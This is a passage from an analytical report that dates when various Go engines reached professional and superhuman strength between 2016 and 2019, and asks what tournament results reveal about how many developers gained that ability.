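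| Engine | Date | Type of evidence | Months after the Lee match | Months after previous engine | Order clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 15 March 2016 | Slow games | 0 | – | – |
| Fine Art | 28 November 2016 | Fast games | 8.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| DeepZenGo | 23 March 2017 | Slow games | 12.3 | 3.8 | No |
| CGI | 17 August 2017 | Mostly games against engines | 17.1 | 4.8 | No |
| Golaxy | 27 April 2018 | Fast games as White without komi | 25.4 | 8.3 | No |
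| ELF OpenGo | 2 May 2018 | Slow games | 25.6 | 0.2 | No |
| HanDol | January 2019 | Even games | About 34 | About 8.5 | No |
| KataGo | June 2019 | Games against ELF OpenGo | About 39 | About 5 | No |

Fine Art clearly came after AlphaGo, because it was still only slightly stronger than an amateur 6-dan at the end of June 2016. The gap was therefore at least three and a half months, and it could have been nearly 14 months if AlphaGo was already good enough when it beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The 8.5 months in the table is a reasonable middle figure, but it could be off by more than three months.

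DeepZenGo's date is also uncertain, because it played no formal slow match between facing Cho Chikun in November 2016 and the World Go Championship the following March. It could have reached the standard at any time in those four months, or earlier, so it may have done so as early as Fine Art. CGI had even fewer chances to show its strength. HanDol's late date is weak evidence of when it reached the standard, since NHN had released it in December 2017, more than a year before it finished its series against top professionals.

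Fewer engines passed the test for superhuman level.

| Engine | Date | Type of evidence | Months after the Lee match | Months after previous engine | Order clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Early January 2017 | Fast games | About 10 | – | – |
| Fine Art | 20 March 2017 | Fast games | 12.2 | About 2.5 | Yes |
| Golaxy | 27 April 2018 | Fast games as White without komi | 25.4 | 13.2 | Yes |
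| ELF OpenGo | 2 May 2018 | Slow games | 25.6 | 0.2 | No |
| KataGo | June 2019 | Games against ELF OpenGo | About 39 | About 13 | Yes |

HanDol is missing because it was one win short. Leela Zero is missing too, although Wu's results suggest that its late networks were superhuman with a large enough search.

The time gap between AlphaGo and Fine Art is short but probably real. Fine Art had won only about one of its eight counted games against Ke Jie up to 10 February 2017, which makes a true win rate above 53% unlikely. AlphaGo had finished its 60 wins more than five weeks earlier. The time gap doesn't measure the difference in Elo, since the two engines never played each other and AlphaGo may have been far above the standard when it first met it.

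The 13-month gap between Fine Art and Golaxy is less certain. Golaxy launched in April 2018 and is unlikely to have been superhuman before March 2017, so the order is fairly certain. But another engine may have reached the standard between them. DeepZenGo and PhoenixGo are the most likely candidates, though neither played enough known games against the very best humans to meet it.

ELF OpenGo's five-day gap behind Golaxy is not meaningful, because it compares the date of a match with the date of an announcement. ELF OpenGo had played its first 14 games against professionals in April. According to PyTorch, the first two used a weaker network and only a quarter as much search as the later games, but the other 12 wins are enough to pass the test. A much earlier date is unlikely, because Facebook began the project only that year.

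KataGo's date is the most exact because Wu trained the network quickly and could test it without waiting for a match. But KataGo may have reached superhuman level less than 13 months after ELF OpenGo. Wu's comparison shows when KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo's final network, and KataGo could have passed the best humans earlier in that run or in a previous one.

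## What the results show about how the ability spread

In March 2016 DeepMind was the only developer with an engine at professional level, and by June 2019 seven others probably had one too. "Spread" can mean that more developers are able to build an engine of a given strength, as happened here, or that more people are able to run one, whoever built it. Improvements to existing engines are easy to mistake for spread but don't count as it.

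Building an engine can be far harder than running one. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo's final network on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks. Running it takes only one, and Tian and colleagues expected a consumer card, the RTX 2060, to do about as well as the one they used. Facebook AI Research (2019) acknowledged that most researchers could not repeat the training even with the code. Its announcement quotes an official of the Korea Baduk Association as saying that almost every competitive professional in South Korea was using ELF OpenGo to analyse games. Facebook chose the quotation, so it may overstate how widely professionals used the engine, but the release clearly gave many people a superhuman engine without the means to build one.

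Tencent's release of PhoenixGo had the same limit. According to the WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*, the developers kept the training code closed because it was tied to Tencent's internal cloud.

Tournaments can't measure growth in the number of users. If a thousand people downloaded ELF OpenGo to study their own games, the list of entrants wouldn't change. Tournaments also can't detect an improvement shared by the whole field, because the results would look the same if every engine gained 300 rating points.

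Tournament results can sometimes reveal new builders, but an old team with a new engine may look like a new builder. The entry list in *AI RYUSEI Tournament 2017, December 9-10* credits the engine Abacus to Tsinghua University, and a Tsinghua team also worked on Golaxy. If the same people built both, the Golaxy that appeared in April 2018 was an improvement to Abacus, which had won two games out of five at Ordos.

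### From entrants to developers

Using tournaments to count developers requires three premises:

1. The entrants represent the developers who have the ability.
2. The entrants built their engines independently.
3. A good result comes from the engine and not from its hardware.

If all three are true, then more strong entrants mean more developers who can build a strong engine.

The first premise fits the results poorly. The main Tokyo event had 32 entrants in March 2016, about 30 a year later, 17 in December 2017 and 14 in December 2018. If entries tracked the number of able developers, that number would have fallen by more than half while engines were overtaking the best humans. More likely, fewer weak engines entered.

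The mix of countries is no more reliable, because it depends on the host country. By Power's count, only four of the 17 programs at the December 2017 tournament in Tokyo came from overseas. At the 2019 tournament in Rizhao, China, eight of the 14 programs were Chinese and one was Japanese.

Differences in hardware are a problem for the third premise, and organisers did little to equalise them. In 2018 the AI Ryusei Executive Committee let entrants use remote machines as long as they attended in person. PhoenixGo's developers rated it as strong professional level on one graphics processor and superhuman on several, so the same program and network could meet or miss the superhuman standard depending on the hardware. This matters less for ELF OpenGo, which beat its professional opponents on a single graphics processor.

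### Links between entrants

The second premise, independence, fails for several of the best-known engines of 2018.

| Entrant | Event in 2018 | Link to another engine |
|---|---|---|
| PhoenixGo | Fuzhou | Same company as Fine Art |
| TSGo | Fuzhou | Based on AQ |
| Octopus | Tencent competition, Nanning | Apparently a Leela derivative |
| Leela Zero | Tencent competition | Network trained partly on ELF OpenGo's data |
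| Rn | AI Ryusei | Leela Zero's network |

Uberdude believed that the two Tencent teams behind PhoenixGo and Fine Art worked independently. The WeChat engineers describe starting from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper, which fits this view. But the two teams had the same employer and tested their engines on the same Go server. It seems fairest to count Tencent as one developer that succeeded twice.

TSGo is a clearer case of double counting, because one user in *A good chance to see LZ vs FineArt* treated it and AQ as the same engine. The four semi-finalists at Fuzhou therefore came from three sources, and one of the three Chinese entries used Japanese work.

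In the thread Bonobo started, Uberdude posted results for the Tencent competition that identified Octopus as "Leela Master". Facebook AI Research reports that ELF OpenGo has played against modified versions of itself in tournaments. Some organisers explicitly allowed entries built on other people's code. Igo & Shogi Channel accepted them for AI Ryusei 2018 if the entrant had permission and added "an explicit unique contrivance".

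A link between two programs should lower the count only for the one that borrowed. Facebook built ELF OpenGo before Leela Zero's volunteers trained on its games, so the link doesn't lower the count for ELF OpenGo. It is unclear whether Leela Zero would have reached professional level without those games. Its network of 25 April 2018 came out a week before Facebook released ELF OpenGo, so it was not trained on them, and it was 694 points weaker than ELF OpenGo in their long match.

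The evidence does not settle whether the April version of Leela Zero played at professional level, for which the threshold is an expected win rate of 30% against ELF OpenGo's four human opponents. The answer depends on ELF OpenGo's rating. Its 20 wins over professionals support a rating of at least 3,804. At that minimum, Leela Zero would be rated 3,110 and its expected win rate would be about 8%. Wang and colleagues assumed a rating of 4,245 for ELF OpenGo, which would put Leela Zero at 3,551 and its expected win rate at about 53%.

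The two projects later became even harder to separate. As Wu notes, their networks are compatible, so each project's network can run in the other's program. An entrant could combine Leela Zero's search with ELF OpenGo's network without building either.

### The number of developers

The table below counts each developer once, from its first demonstration, even if it built several engines or later stopped competing.

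| By the end of | Developers at professional level | Countries | Developers at superhuman level | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 (DeepMind, Tencent) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 4 (adding the DeepZenGo and CGI teams) | 4 | 2 (DeepMind, Tencent) | 2 |
| 2018 | 6 (adding Golaxy's developers and Facebook) | 5 | 4 (adding Golaxy's developers and Facebook) | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 (adding NHN and David Wu) | 6 | 5 (adding David Wu) | 3 |

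The 2016 figure for superhuman level is zero partly because AlphaGo finished its 60 online wins a few days into January 2017.

CGI and KataGo are in the table mainly because of their games against other engines. Without them, the number of developers who had reached professional level by the end of 2019 falls to six, in five countries. Tian and colleagues credit Leela Zero with superhuman skill and put PhoenixGo, AQ and MiniGo, another open engine, at a similar level, but they give no results for these engines against people. Accepting their judgement would add three developers to the full count, bringing it to 11, because PhoenixGo's developer, Tencent, is already included.

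The superhuman count is also sensitive to small changes. With one more win, HanDol would have passed, adding a sixth developer and a fourth country.

Even on the generous reading, the number of developers with professional-level programs grew steadily, by only two a year. The number of people who could run a superhuman engine probably grew much faster after May 2018, but the tournaments did not measure this.

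### Two published methods

DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016 and AlphaGo Zero's in October 2017. Either paper could help explain why other developers caught up when they did.

Fine Art, DeepZenGo and probably CGI had reached professional level before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared in October 2017, so it can't have helped them get there. The versions of Fine Art and DeepZenGo that played in early 2017 can't have used the newer methods, although Tian and colleagues list both programs among the proprietary implementations of those methods.

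Wu and colleagues write that CGI's policy networks follow those in the first AlphaGo paper with slight changes, such as one extra input for the position of a ko, and that its search basically follows AlphaGo's too. A university lab could afford the computing, since the 30 million self-play games took about three weeks on four gaming cards and training each value network took about two more weeks.

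DeepMind's paper doesn't deserve all the credit, though. CGI already used a neural network when the paper came out, and CGI Lab thanks Detlef Schmicker for sharing the data behind it. Pascutto's talk abstract, *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, describes three successive advances: a new search method in 2006, then neural networks, then better reinforcement learning. Several teams discovered for themselves that networks worked well in Go. CGI began developing a value network seven months after DeepMind's paper described one, so it more likely took that idea from DeepMind.

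Reading the first AlphaGo paper was also not enough to produce a strong engine. Akira, a hobby project that entered AI Ryusei in 2017, drew on that paper. In November 2018, its developer, 渡辺 (Watanabe, 2018), still called it weak, partly because it did not generate its own training positions. The project's long-term goal was to match the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol.

The October 2017 paper probably explains several of the engines that appeared in 2018, because their developers say they built on it. Tian and Zitnick wrote that Facebook set out early that year to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, and by Tian's timeline it had an engine ready to play professionals by April. PhoenixGo reached the Fox server even earlier, in January. Its developers thanked DeepMind for a paper that let engineers who were not Go experts build a strong engine.

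The newer method required far more computing. Tian estimated that one graphics processor would take 15.5 years to generate AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. CGI's 30 million games took the equivalent of 12 weeks on one graphics processor. Each AlphaGo Zero game therefore took roughly 400 times as much computing, ignoring differences between the processors. Most of the difference comes from the search that AlphaGo Zero ran before every move, while the older method let the network play its moves directly.

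So the newer method made it easier for a company with idle machines to start from nothing, but not necessarily for a hobbyist. PhoenixGo used thousands of WeChat's servers. Maru's developer also began a version without human games in June 2018, but used only computers an individual could own. According to the entry statement *囲碁プログラム「Maru」*, this meant giving up AlphaGo Zero's tree search in training. KataGo greatly reduced the computing power needed, but not until 2019.

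Even with the new paper, other developers had much to work out for themselves. Tian and colleagues had to choose several settings that DeepMind had not specified. They also drew on the AlphaZero paper of December 2017, which removed a slow step from the training. In one of Facebook's tests, a network trained for a day by AlphaZero's method beat one trained by AlphaGo Zero's method 100–0. Some of the progress usually credited to the October paper may therefore be due to the December one.

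The results alone can't separate these causes. Three developers besides DeepMind reached professional level in the 19 months between the Lee Sedol match and the AlphaGo Zero paper. Another four did so in the 26 months from the paper to the end of 2019. That is about one every six and a half months in both periods, so the count shows no acceleration. But it leaves out Leela Zero, AQ and MiniGo, whose dates are doubtful. Adding them to the later period would shorten the interval to less than four months, so with this few developers, whether the pace appears to change depends on how those three are counted.

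Graphics cards also got faster during the same years, and AlphaGo's fame probably attracted money. pookpooi wrote in 2017 that DolBaram had received government support to switch to deep learning. Developers could learn from AlphaGo's games too. In *The 1st World AI Go Open 2017*, Uberdude noticed DolBaram invading a corner very early, as AlphaGo did, and wondered whether it had discovered the idea independently, which its results can't show.

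Most likely, the 2016 paper sped up development of the 2016 and 2017 engines, whose developers already had working Go programs or large budgets, and the later papers brought in teams with neither a Go program nor much knowledge of the game. The evidence is weaker for Golaxy, because *Golaxy Brief Introduction* doesn't say which published method the developers started from.

### Engines missing from the count

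DeepMind and David Wu entered none of these tournaments, so a count based on tournaments alone would miss two of the eight developers whose programs reached professional level. NHN would not appear in that count until August 2019, more than a year and a half after it released HanDol.

Online accounts help fill the gap, but they can also inflate the count of engines. Besides Jueyi, Fine Art apparently used the names Xing Tian and LiLong on Fox. PhoenixGo played there as BensonDarr and 金毛测试 ("Golden Retriever test"), and as cronus on a server for engines, according to Zeng and colleagues. Someone counting strong accounts on Fox could have counted five engines when there were only two, both from Tencent.

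More than eight developers had probably reached professional level by the end of 2019. Some accounts may have belonged to developers nobody has identified. GodMoves, which beat Zen on KGS in 2016, could have been an engine or a person. A company could also have trained a strong engine for its own use and never played a public game, and nobody can estimate how many did. The WeChat team had a strong engine about three months after DeepMind's paper, using servers that would otherwise have been idle, and other large companies had idle servers too.
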